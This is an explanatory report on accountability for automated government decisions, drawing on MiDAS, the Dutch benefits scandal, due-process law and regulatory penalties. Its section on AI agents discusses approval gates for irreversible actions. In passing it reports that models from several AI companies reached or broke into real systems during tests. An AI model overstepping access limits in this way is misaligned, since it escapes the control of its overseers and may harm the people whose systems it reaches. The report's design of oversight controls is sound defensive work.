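Poor records are part of the problem. The compensation office rejected 14,805 parents after a quick check and recognised them only after a full assessment. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reported that the newspaper NRC had also found the opposite mistake, with sources saying the ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Sandra Palmen, the minister in charge of the operation, called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete, but she also explained that the old mailing records show only that the authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. The only way to identify parents recognised solely because of missing records would be to repeat their full assessments. Palmen refuses because this would delay the operation and alarm parents who were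 promised they could keep the money.

When members of parliament asked how many people had received enough help to move on with their lives, the government said it could not give a number. Some of the losses are years of family life, which money can't restore. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) described two sisters, aged 12 and 13, who had only recently come home from a foster family. The government had promised to reassess the files of all the children taken into care but has not yet done so. In November 2026, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, a ruling that may bring those children money.

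A holding period alone would not have prevented this. If officials had waited 20 days and then applied the same harsh rules, the families would still have lost their money. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to check individual cases and has the power to cancel the decision.

### Sorting an AI agent's actions

An AI agent can send messages, change records or make payments by itself, so it may do something irreversible before a person has checked it. Singapore launched its framework for such agents in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. IMDA updated it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework treats reversibility as one factor in how much harm an agent could do. An agent can move a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but it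 cannot take back an email it sent to an outsider. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments.

Dayos sorted the types of request its IT helpdesk receives by scoring how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. An AI agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer regularly audits a selection. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a solution, which an engineer must approve. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

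This is a sensible method, but Dayos's account doesn't include how often the agent makes mistakes. Its sorting is also debatable, because it counts requests for access to systems as fully reversible. Staff can withdraw the access later, but by then someone may have read a confidential file. Organisations should consider both whether they can undo an action and what could happen before they do.

If the benefits agency gave an agent some of its debt work, it could sort the actions like this:

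| Action | Can the agency undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Put a claim in a caseworker's queue | Yes | The agent may act, and staff audit a sample |
| Pause a deduction | Yes, by resuming it later | The agent may act, and a caseworker hears about it the same day |
| Send a debt letter | No, because the claimant may pay or borrow at once | A caseworker approves each letter |
| Start a deduction | Partly, because a refund may come too late | A caseworker approves it, and the holding period applies |
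| Delete a pay record | No | The agent has no permission to delete records |

The agency should enforce these rules in the software that carries out the actions. An instruction to the agent, such as "Ask before you send a letter", is weaker because the agent may ignore or lose track of it. IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default if the approver can't be reached. Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had reached real systems during tests, so developers should apply the same limits when testing an agent.

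Sorting actions individually can miss dangerous combinations. Tallam points out that an agent can take a series of steps that are each permitted but together do something nobody authorised. For example, reading a claimant's file and emailing an employer might both be routine, but an agent that did one after the other could reveal that the claimant is on benefits. The software therefore has to check what the agent has already done, and may need to require approval for an email it would otherwise allow.

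Too many approval requests lead to rubber-stamping, so it is often better to make the action reversible. The agency could move deleted files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, or hold an agent's outgoing emails for an hour so that staff can cancel them. Its caseworkers would then have more time for the debt letters, where their approval matters most.

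## Giving affected people notice, reasons, appeal and compensation

The benefits agency's 20-day holding period helps a wrongly charged claimant only if they know about the debt and can get someone to cancel it. A fair procedure has six steps. The agency tells the claimant that a model was involved and gives reasons specific enough to contest. If the claimant disputes the result, a person with the power to change it reviews the dispute and decides it by a deadline. The agency then corrects the mistake and compensates the claimant for the harm. These steps cost money, and American courts have a test for how much of this procedure a government owes people.

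### The Mathews test

The US Constitution forbids the government to take someone's property without "due process of law", but it doesn't specify the process. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, decided in 1976. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. He could have had one afterwards, with full back payment if he won. The Court ruled that this was enough, and that judges should weigh three factors:

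1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of more safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court thought the risk of error was fairly low because disability decisions depend mainly on doctors' reports, which a claimant can dispute in writing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, partly because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on. The difference between the two groups can be small. Justice Brennan pointed out in his dissent that Eldridge had lost the family home to foreclosure after his disability payments stopped. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the Court's test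 considers errors and costs but not dignity, including a person's interest in being heard before the state takes something from them.

For the benefits agency, the private interest is $1,500 on average, which a claimant may need for rent. If 5% of flags are wrong and caseworkers catch 60% of those, 240 people a year get a wrong letter. Suppose a caseworker phoned everyone who gets a letter before the first deduction, and the calls caught three-quarters of the remaining errors. They would save 180 people a year from paying a total of $270,000 they don't owe. But the agency sends about 11,640 letters a year, so half-hour calls would take 5,820 hours and require four more caseworkers. If each costs the agency $70,000 a year, the calls would cost $280,000, slightly more than the false debts they prevent.

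Calling only the people who ask would cost much less. If one in ten asked, the agency would need less than half of one caseworker's time, and people who know they owe nothing have the most reason to ask. The government's interest is therefore a good reason not to phone everyone, but a poor reason to refuse to hear a claimant who objects before the deduction. The case for hearing the claimant first is even stronger if the agency alleges fraud, because fraud depends on what the claimant knew and intended, which a pay record doesn't show.

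### Technological due process

Most later work applying these ideas to automated systems stems from Danielle Citron's article *Technological Due Process* (2008). Citron, an American law professor, starts from two legal protections. The public can comment when an agency makes a general rule, and a person can get a hearing when an official applies that rule to them. Software can bypass both. A programmer who misreads a statute has in effect written a new rule without public comment, and the program then applies it to thousands of people without giving any of them a hearing. In Colorado, for example, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

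Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that agencies can give proper reasons. She also proposed that hearing officers learn about automation bias and explain in detail how far they relied on the computer.

She also argued that the Mathews test needs adjusting for software. A judge considering only one claimant's $1,500 debt would never order a $20,000 expert examination of the code. But if the examination finds a fault that has wrongly charged 90 people $1,500 each, it corrects $135,000 of false debts and prevents the same mistake in future cases. The second factor should therefore include the value of a safeguard to everyone the software affects. However, nobody knows beforehand whether an examination will find anything, and most disputes concern one person's circumstances. An agency could reserve the expensive examinations for cases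 where the reviewer suspects a fault that affects other people too.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who had committed fraud. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes the financial pressure behind the change. The agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor found that it may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

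The most detailed account of the process is in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a federal appeals court ruling. It rests on the claimants' allegations, which the court had to accept as true at that stage:

1. MiDAS looked for mismatches between claimants' records and their employers', going back six years. It also spread a person's earnings evenly across each quarter, much as Robodebt did with a year's income. Someone who worked for part of a quarter and truthfully reported no income for another week appeared to be lying.
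2. The system put a multiple-choice questionnaire in the claimant's online account, which many people no longer used. The form did not explain the suspicion. It did ask why the claimant had believed they were entitled to benefits, and one of the possible answers was "I needed the money".
3. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, or gave an incriminating answer, MiDAS automatically recorded that they had committed fraud.
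4. The agency stopped any current benefits and demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount. Many people faced penalties of $10,000 to $50,000.
5. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but most learned of the finding only after that. The agency then took money from their wages and tax refunds.

With the same penalty, the benefits agency's average debt of $1,500 would become $7,500.

Some officials had doubts about the automated fraud findings. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* records that Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had unsuccessfully recommended against the automated fraud logic. The head of overpayment collection had no power to stop collecting. In August 2015 the agency's director switched off the automatic findings after staff warned that the system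 was finding fraud too often. The next month, the US Department of Labor wrote that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system". The director replied that the agency's staff had found no such limit in the rules.

The first state review, in 2016, covered about 22,000 of the findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) helped to publicise that figure. A fuller review followed in August 2017, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for every unappealed fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015.

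| Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | About 70% |

The investigators' findings were correct more often, but nearly half were still wrong. The two groups may also have differed to begin with, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the investigators helped.

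The agency reported that in most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. These people owed some money, but the system treated their honest mistakes as fraud and imposed penalties that cost them far more than the overpayment. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

### Notice and reasons

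A notice can only help people if it reaches them. Teddy Broe, one of the Michigan claimants, missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. By the time he appealed, the agency wanted more than $8,000. The benefits agency should write to claimants by post as well as online, and should not start deductions if the letter comes back undelivered.

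The letter should also mention the model, because this suggests to the claimant what kind of mistake to look for, such as a payslip that software has misread. A general statement on the agency's website that it uses AI is much less useful, since it doesn't tell claimants whether a model picked out their file.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Michigan's notices gave the agency's reasons for thinking it had overpaid someone, but not its reasons for thinking the person had deliberately caused the overpayment. Claimants therefore could not answer the accusation of intent, which carried the penalty.

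The EU's highest court set a more demanding standard in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator had turned a customer down because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which did not adequately explain the assessment. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Providing the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. Explaining how much different data would have changed the result may help.

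If the company considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must give that part to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A country cannot make a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right to an explanation.

A letter saying "Our system found a discrepancy in your income" would fail this standard. A better letter to the claimant with the misread pay record would be: "Your employer paid you $2,000 in March. We treated this as two weeks' pay, but you reported $1,000 a fortnight. If the $2,000 was for four weeks, you owe nothing." The claimant can settle the matter with one payslip. The letter reveals only the claimant's own data and how the agency read them, not the score that triggers a flag. This should ease the worry agencies sometimes have that detailed reasons teach people how to avoid detection.

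The Austrian case concerned automated decisions, so the benefits agency would argue that it doesn't apply because caseworkers make the agency's decisions. The SCHUFA ruling limits that argument. Article 86 of the EU AI Act avoids the problem because it covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a person takes them. A person seriously affected by such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Because it depends on the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems, claimants may not be able to use it before December 2027.

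### A reviewer with power, and a deadline

Grant Bauserman, another Michigan claimant, disputed a bill for $19,910 on time and submitted his evidence. The state's hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which seized his tax refund in June 2015 and did not decide until September that he had been entitled to his benefits. An appeal like this gives little protection, because the agency could take the money before anyone had decided it.

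The UK relaxed its rules on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a general ban that had narrow exceptions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the new approach as more permissive and based on safeguards. Organisations can generally make significant decisions without a human, but must tell the people affected about those decisions and let them make their case, get a human to intervene, and contest the result. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records, which would matter to an agency that pays disability benefits. The safeguards cover only decisions without meaningful human involvement. If a caseworker is meaningfully involved, claimants have to rely on ordinary administrative law and the agency's appeal process.

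Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law in May 2026, before that law took effect. The new law focuses on affected people's rights. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that it removes several earlier duties, including impact assessments. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

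The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires an organisation that makes an adverse decision with significant help from an automated system to explain the decision and the system's role within 30 days. The affected person can have wrong data corrected and ask for "meaningful human review". The bill defines this review well, requiring a trained reviewer who has the authority to change the decision, looks at the available primary evidence, and does not simply default to the system's output. For the benefits agency, the primary evidence is the pay record.

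The right has large gaps, though. Organisations must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and they can meet the separate duty to give advance notice with a prominent public posting. The law covers public benefits but excludes activities related to fraud prevention technology. A state that built a system like MiDAS could argue that this exclusion applies.

None of these laws gives the benefits agency a complete timetable, so it has to set its own. It could promise a decision within 20 working days of a dispute and pause recovery until then. If one in ten people who receive a letter disputes the debt, the agency would get about 23 disputes a week. At an hour each, these would take most of one reviewer's 30 productive hours, so one reviewer and a trained substitute could realistically keep the promise.

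The benefits agency also needs to decide what happens when it misses the deadline. The Dutch compensation office missed most of the deadlines judges set for it. The agency could cancel any debt it hasn't reviewed in time, unless the head of appeals gives a signed reason for a single extension. Some people who owe money would then avoid paying during a backlog, but the agency can prevent that by hiring reviewers, while claimants can do nothing about the delay.

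### Why appeals cannot measure error

The agency already counts successful appeals, but that count understates how often the model is wrong if some wrongly charged people don't appeal. Suppose the model flags 12,000 people in a year, 1,800 of them (15%) wrongly, and caseworkers miss every error. If one in ten of the wrongly charged people appeals, and all of them win, the agency records 180 reversals, or 1.5% of all flags. The head of debt recovery could truthfully tell the board that this figure is well within the 5% tolerance, even though the true error rate is three times the tolerance.

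The share of appeals that succeed is misleading in the other direction. If another 120 people who do owe the money appeal and lose, 60% of appeals succeed. The same year's work then gives figures of 1.5% and 60%, neither of which is close to 15%. The Supreme Court faced this problem in Mathews, where the reversal rates ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on which decisions were counted. It treated the figures as relevant but not decisive.

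Michigan shows how much appeals can understate an agency's error rate. Claimants' appeals had resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7% of the total, so an agency that counted only successful appeals as errors would have estimated its error rate at 7% at most. When the Michigan agency reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed, it reversed 70% of them.

People may not appeal because they haven't seen the letter, don't understand it, or assume that the computer is right. Others pay because $1,500 is less than a lawyer would charge. A worse procedure can therefore make the model seem to have improved. If the benefits agency made its letters so confusing that only one wrongly charged person in 20 appealed, reversals would fall to 90, or 0.75% of flags.

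The agency's weekly audit of 100 random flags is the right source for the error rate because it doesn't depend on who complains. Appeals are better at revealing what causes the errors. A claimant who is paid every four weeks knows why the debt is wrong, while a random sample may contain hardly anyone in that position.

### Searching for similar cases

If one wrongly charged person in ten appeals, each successful appeal represents about ten people with a wrong debt. The agency should therefore have a duty to look for the others:

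1. The reviewer records why the debt was wrong, and whether the cause could affect anyone else. A typing error by the claimant probably couldn't, but a misread payslip could.
2. If it could, the head of data searches the logs within five working days for every claim with the same features, including those whose deadline for appeal has passed.
3. The head of appeals pauses recovery for everyone on the list.
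4. Caseworkers re-examine the files. They write to people only once they know the result, so that those who do owe money don't get false hope.
5. The agency cancels the wrong debts and refunds the money without waiting for anyone to apply.

Suppose a claimant wins an appeal because the software counted four weeks' pay as two weeks' pay. The agency searches for similar cases and finds 150 other people paid every four weeks. Re-examining their files takes 50 hours. If 90 of the debts are wrong, the agency corrects $135,000 in debts. If it had waited for appeals, it would probably have heard from nine of those people.

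The main objection is that a search after each of the 180 successful appeals a year would take up much of the head of data's time, and a careless search could reopen thousands of sound decisions. Requiring a search only when the cause of an error may have affected other people keeps the work manageable, but it also gives a busy reviewer a reason to call every error a one-off. The agency can have a second person check a sample of those classifications. It can also require a search whenever two appeals succeed for the same reason, however the reviewer classified them.

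Australia's government had no such duty when it lost a Robodebt case before a tribunal in 2017, and it kept using the same method on other people for two more years.

Michigan eventually corrected its cases as a group. By February 2019 it had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, most of whom would have got nothing by appealing, because the deadline had passed. About 500 people had not claimed their refunds, and the State of Michigan asked the public to help find them in *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). Paying refunds into the bank accounts an agency already uses for benefits would leave it with fewer people to find.

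### Refunds and compensation

A refund returns the money the agency took but doesn't cover the claimant's resulting losses. Patti Cahoo's landlord evicted her for unpaid rent after a false fraud finding, and Kristen Mendyk filed for bankruptcy. Carr reports that many people spent their refunds on legal fees from their appeals.

Bauserman sued the agency in September 2015, on behalf of himself and others in the same position. The state first argued that he had filed too late, and an appeals court agreed in 2017. But in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the time limit started on the day the agency took someone's property, which meant Bauserman's and Broe's claims were on time.

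The state then argued that it did not have to pay damages for breaching its own constitution. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven judges disagreed. They reasoned that a right without a remedy is no right at all, and that courts can award damages unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. The ordinary process for challenging a benefits decision was not adequate, because these claimants were suing over the loss of their property without a hearing. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a right to damages, partly because judges would otherwise be deciding how the state spends public money. [The third would have kept an older, narrower test.]

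The parties agreed on a $20 million settlement three months later, and the court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). More than 3,000 people shared the money, an average of less than $6,700 each before legal costs. Most of the roughly 40,000 wrongly accused people got no share. The court's order, quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), limited the group to those who had to pay, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to be heard.

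A separate federal lawsuit against individual officials and contractors went worse for the claimants. The Sixth Circuit let part of it proceed in 2019, but in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) the court found that the remaining plaintiffs had failed to prove their case about the procedures. Colorado's new law would not help people in this position either, because it creates no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must usually first give the organisation 60 days to fix a violation.

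The benefits agency can spare people such lawsuits by deciding in advance what it will pay. It could refund wrong deductions with interest within five working days and add a fixed $200. If it wrongly took money from 240 people in a year, the fixed payments would cost $48,000. People with larger losses, such as bank charges or an eviction, could claim those separately with evidence. A fixed sum will overpay some people and underpay others, but the agency can pay it at once, while thousands of Dutch parents have waited years for officials to assess their individual losses.

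## Attaching consequences to failure

The benefits agency's refunds and fixed payments come out of its budget, so a manager who ignored every audit warning for a year would personally lose nothing. Managers have a stronger reason to act on a warning if they would lose something by ignoring it. Possible consequences range from an order to repair the system to a ban on the person who ran it.

### What each consequence is good for

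| Consequence | Who can usually impose it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective order | A regulator or court | It gets the fault fixed by a set date | It costs a careless organisation little |
| Loss of permission to operate | A regulator, or whoever approved the system | It stops the harm at once | It also hurts people who depend on the service |
| Fine | A regulator or court | It can remove the profit from breaking a rule | Shareholders or taxpayers pay, not the people who decided |
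| Compensation | A court, or the organisation itself | The money goes to the people harmed | Some losses are hard to prove, and some people never claim |
| Reduced pay | The employer | It is quick, and the employer can match it to the fault | It depends on a board that is willing to do it |
| Dismissal | The employer | It removes someone who should not run the system | The person may get a similar job elsewhere |
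| Ban | A regulator or court | It follows the person to the next employer | It is slow, and many occupations have no such power |

Fines work best against a company that profits from breaking a rule, but they work poorly against a public agency because the money moves from one government account to another. Taxpayers funded the Robodebt settlements, for example. An order to fix the system or stop using it is usually more effective against an agency.

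A regulator can also issue progressively stricter orders. The Australian Government's *Cyber Security Act 2024* (2024), which sets security standards for internet-connected devices, provides for compliance notices, stop notices and recall notices. If a company does not comply with a recall notice, the government can tell the public. An AI regulator could similarly order a supplier to repair a model, then to stop selling it, and finally to withdraw it from customers.

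Bans mostly apply to people working in finance and to company directors. In Great Britain, the Insolvency Service can seek to disqualify a director in any industry, but a public official who ran a model badly will rarely face anything similar.

### TSB's failed migration

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. TSB had belonged to Lloyds Banking Group until 2014 and still ran on Lloyds's systems, which its contract allowed until 2024. After the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid in 2015, TSB decided to move to a version of Sabadell's platform. The regulator, the PRA, describes what followed in its *Final Notice* (2022) to the bank and its *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer.

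TSB first planned to move in November 2017, a date it later acknowledged was "deliberately ambitious" and "based on very little information". It then announced a new date of early 2018 almost a month before it had finished the new plan. That plan relied on thorough testing, but the work soon fell behind again.

The new platform used two data centres running side by side, so that one could carry on if the other failed. In the final weeks, TSB's IT staff agreed to the supplier's proposal to test only one of them. They decided this informally, did not document it, and did not tell anyone more senior because they did not see it as a risk. After the move, faults in how the two centres worked together disrupted the bank's app and website.

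The supplier was SABIS, a part of Sabadell that Abarca had helped run before he joined TSB. It had no experience managing British subcontractors, and it relied on 85 other companies for this project (Technology's Legal Edge, *Managing migration and go live risk*, 2023). On 5 April 2018, SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready. Three of its four most important subcontractors had sent confirmations, and it expected the fourth soon. But some tests were unfinished, and nearly all the assurances came with caveats.

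Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined its subcontractors' assurances or ask for an updated letter. On 17 April he told the board in a single paragraph that it could rely on SABIS's confirmation. The board's papers included a 972-page main memo but not the letter. A week earlier the board had given up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds system, and it was largely impossible to go back once the data had moved.

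The data arrived intact, but services failed online, by phone and in all 550 branches. The problems affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve them until December. It paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Mortgage Solutions' *TSB hit with £48m fine over operational failings* (2022). Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures* put the bank's costs at £366 million and reported that the chief executive lost his job.

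In December 2022, the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million (*Final Notice*, 2022) and the PRA fined it another £18.9 million. According to the Bank of England, the total would have been £69.5 million without a 30% discount for settling. In April 2023, five years after the failure, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier. The fine was 15% of his annual pay of £777,357, less the same 30% discount, or about a tenth of a year's pay. The PRA did not find that he had been reckless or dishonest.

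Naming an owner made it easy for the PRA to know whom to investigate, but it did not prevent the failure. Abarca's statement of responsibilities covered the migration, and he was the registered owner of the risk that it would disrupt services. He had been cautious enough in 2017 to play a key part in postponing the move, but he made the mistake of passing on an assurance without checking what it was based on. The benefits agency's head of data would make the same mistake by approving a new model because the supplier wrote that it had passed its tests.

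### How often individuals face action

Few senior managers have faced a penalty like Abarca's. Bovill, a consultancy, made an early count, reported in Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR*. It found one enforcement action from 64 FCA investigations, more than half of which were still open. A later freedom of information response, the FCA's *Reference Case Number*, covers cases closed between January 2022 and late 2024. Of 30 outcomes for senior managers, two were fines or public censures, none was a ban, and 28 involved no formal action. Both counts exclude PRA cases, such as those against Abarca and Hunter.

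The FCA does punish individuals for worse conduct. It banned a former chief executive and fined him almost £270,000 for dishonestly acting as a front for a disqualified director, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA bans and fines ex-CEO after misconduct led to £4m losses* (2026). In September the FCA (2026) decided to ban a pension adviser and fine him £742,700 for recklessness. A manager who merely supervised a system badly is harder to punish, because the regulator has to prove what a reasonable person would have done.

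The process is also slow. The 101 investigations of all kinds that the FCA closed between November 2024 and July 2025 had lasted 62 months on average, according to *A View From The Exchange* by the law firm Ashurst. During the same period, the FCA opened seven new cases against senior managers, three of them chief executives. Umesh (2026) reported in *FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals* that the FCA has since proposed higher fines on individuals because tribunals had forced it to reduce some.

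A small number of penalties could mean that the regime is weak, or that managers now behave well enough not to need them. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) favours the second explanation. In its survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour for the better. Reid objected in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of regulated firms. A bigger problem is that these managers were answering their own regulator, and the PRA acknowledged this as a reason for caution.

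Independent evidence supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. In an annual survey of bank staff, the share who thought their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The regime had already begun in 2016, and the survey covered more employees over time, so the results cannot show how much of the increase the regime caused.

The PRA also found nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018 that led firms to cut someone's variable pay. It could not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent. Still, employers' cuts far outnumbered the regulators' fines, so a count of fines alone understates how often bankers lose money over failures.

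### Certifying accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, makes executives vouch for their company's reports before anyone discovers a failure. A listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must sign a certificate with each annual and quarterly report, stating that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if they did so wilfully.

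A signature makes it harder to plead ignorance, but prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. In 2009 a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

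Research on what the certificates changed is mixed. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) studied a 2002 order that made executives of more than 900 large companies swear to their accounts. Share prices hardly reacted to whether executives signed, so investors seem to have learned little from the signatures. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Act, companies used accounting estimates less and business decisions more to make their profits look better. For example, a company might cut research to meet a profit target, and its executives can legally certify accounts that reflect such a decision. The Act also tightened the rules for auditors, so the certificates may not have caused either change.

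A certificate for an AI system is most useful if it contains facts that someone can check. A signed claim that "the model is safe and fair" would be nearly worthless. The owner of the benefits agency's model could instead sign a quarterly statement that they had read all 13 weekly audits. The statement would also give the highest number of wrong flags, the date when staff last tested the fallback, and every unanswered warning.

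### The deterrence sum

A penalty that sounds severe can still be too small to deter anyone. Suppose a contractor reviews flags for the benefits agency. The work takes 16 hours a day, which requires about 2.7 caseworkers at $60,000 a year each. The contractor would save $160,000 a year by approving every flag unread, and the agency would detect this one time in ten.

Expected penalty = chance of detection × penalty

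Suppose a contractor would save $160,000 by skipping a review and has a 10% chance of being fined for it. A $500,000 fine has an expected cost of only $50,000, so the contractor would gain $110,000 on average by skipping the review. The fine would have to be at least $1.6 million to eliminate the average gain.

The agency can also raise the chance of detection. If planted test cases exposed the contractor half the time, any penalty above $320,000 would be enough. This is usually better, because a small contractor may go bankrupt before it pays $1.6 million.

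In practice, enforcement often deters less than this calculation suggests. With a 30% discount for settling, a $2 million fine falls to $1.4 million, which is too low to deter the contractor. Detection also doesn't guarantee punishment. If only two in 30 detected cases led to a penalty, as in the FCA's figures, the contractor's chance of being penalized would be one in 150, and the penalty would have to exceed $24 million. The FCA's ratio understates the risk to wrongdoers, since some of the managers it investigated had probably done nothing wrong.

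The person who decides to skip the review usually gets only a small part of the savings. If a manager at the contractor expected a $10,000 bonus for cutting costs, a one-in-ten chance of losing more than $100,000 would outweigh it. A modest personal penalty can therefore deter as well as a large corporate one. GRIP quoted a specialist who said that a board of directors "nods off" when told about company fines but listens when its own members could be fined or disqualified. The calculation of bonus against penalty leaves out conscience and professional pride, which stop many people from skipping a review even when they would gain from it.

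### Personal liability for AI executives

In 2026, after models from several AI companies had broken into real systems, commentators argued over whether executives should face personal penalties. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, argued that company fines are "just another line item" while executives can earn billions from risky decisions. Tsetis invests in Anthropic and xAI, and used to lead a company that sold hair growth supplements. He wrote that being legally responsible for the supplements' safety made him worry about dangers that weren't on any checklist. He would punish executives only for decisions such as releasing a system they know is seriously dangerous, ignoring their safety team or hiding problems from regulators.

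American food and drug law can be stricter than that. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 after inspectors found rats in a warehouse. Park knew about the problem and had left it to subordinates. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended any harm, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so.

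Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, called for massive fines and prison sentences, for managers as well as companies. Baker would prefer sensible regulation but does not trust the current US administration to provide it, and thinks existing laws would be enough if prosecutors used them. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) asks whether executives would add safeguards if they faced prosecution whenever their systems broke the law. They might, but such a rule would also punish executives who had taken every sensible precaution.

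In November, Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* reported that the Australian government was considering making it a crime for an AI company to neglect reasonable precautions against its models causing harm. The idea came from an official review, and the government has said it will carry out all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪* (葉, 2026). The proposal is based on the UK's Bribery Act 2010, which makes companies answer for bribes paid on their behalf. The Australian offence would not require an existing crime such as bribery, and a company would be liable unless it could prove that its safeguards were good enough.

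The British Parliament rejected a similar burden of proof for bank managers. The burden is easier to defend when it falls on a company, which holds the test results and cannot go to prison. The Australian government also worries about driving companies away, and The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes the government's difficulty in punishing poor safety without discouraging investment.

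Tsetis's version is the easiest to justify, because it punishes choices the executive could have avoided. But it depends on written warnings, so an executive could escape punishment by discouraging staff from putting bad news in writing. The law would also need to require safety teams to record their concerns and send them to the board.

### Scapegoats, reluctant candidates and concealment

Punishing one person can let everyone else off. After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, only the safety driver faced criminal charges. Investigators can reduce this risk by first examining whoever had the most power over the cause, then those with less. In the TSB case, the regulators fined both the bank and Abarca. He had real authority over the supplier, so he was a scapegoat only if others with similar authority went unpunished.

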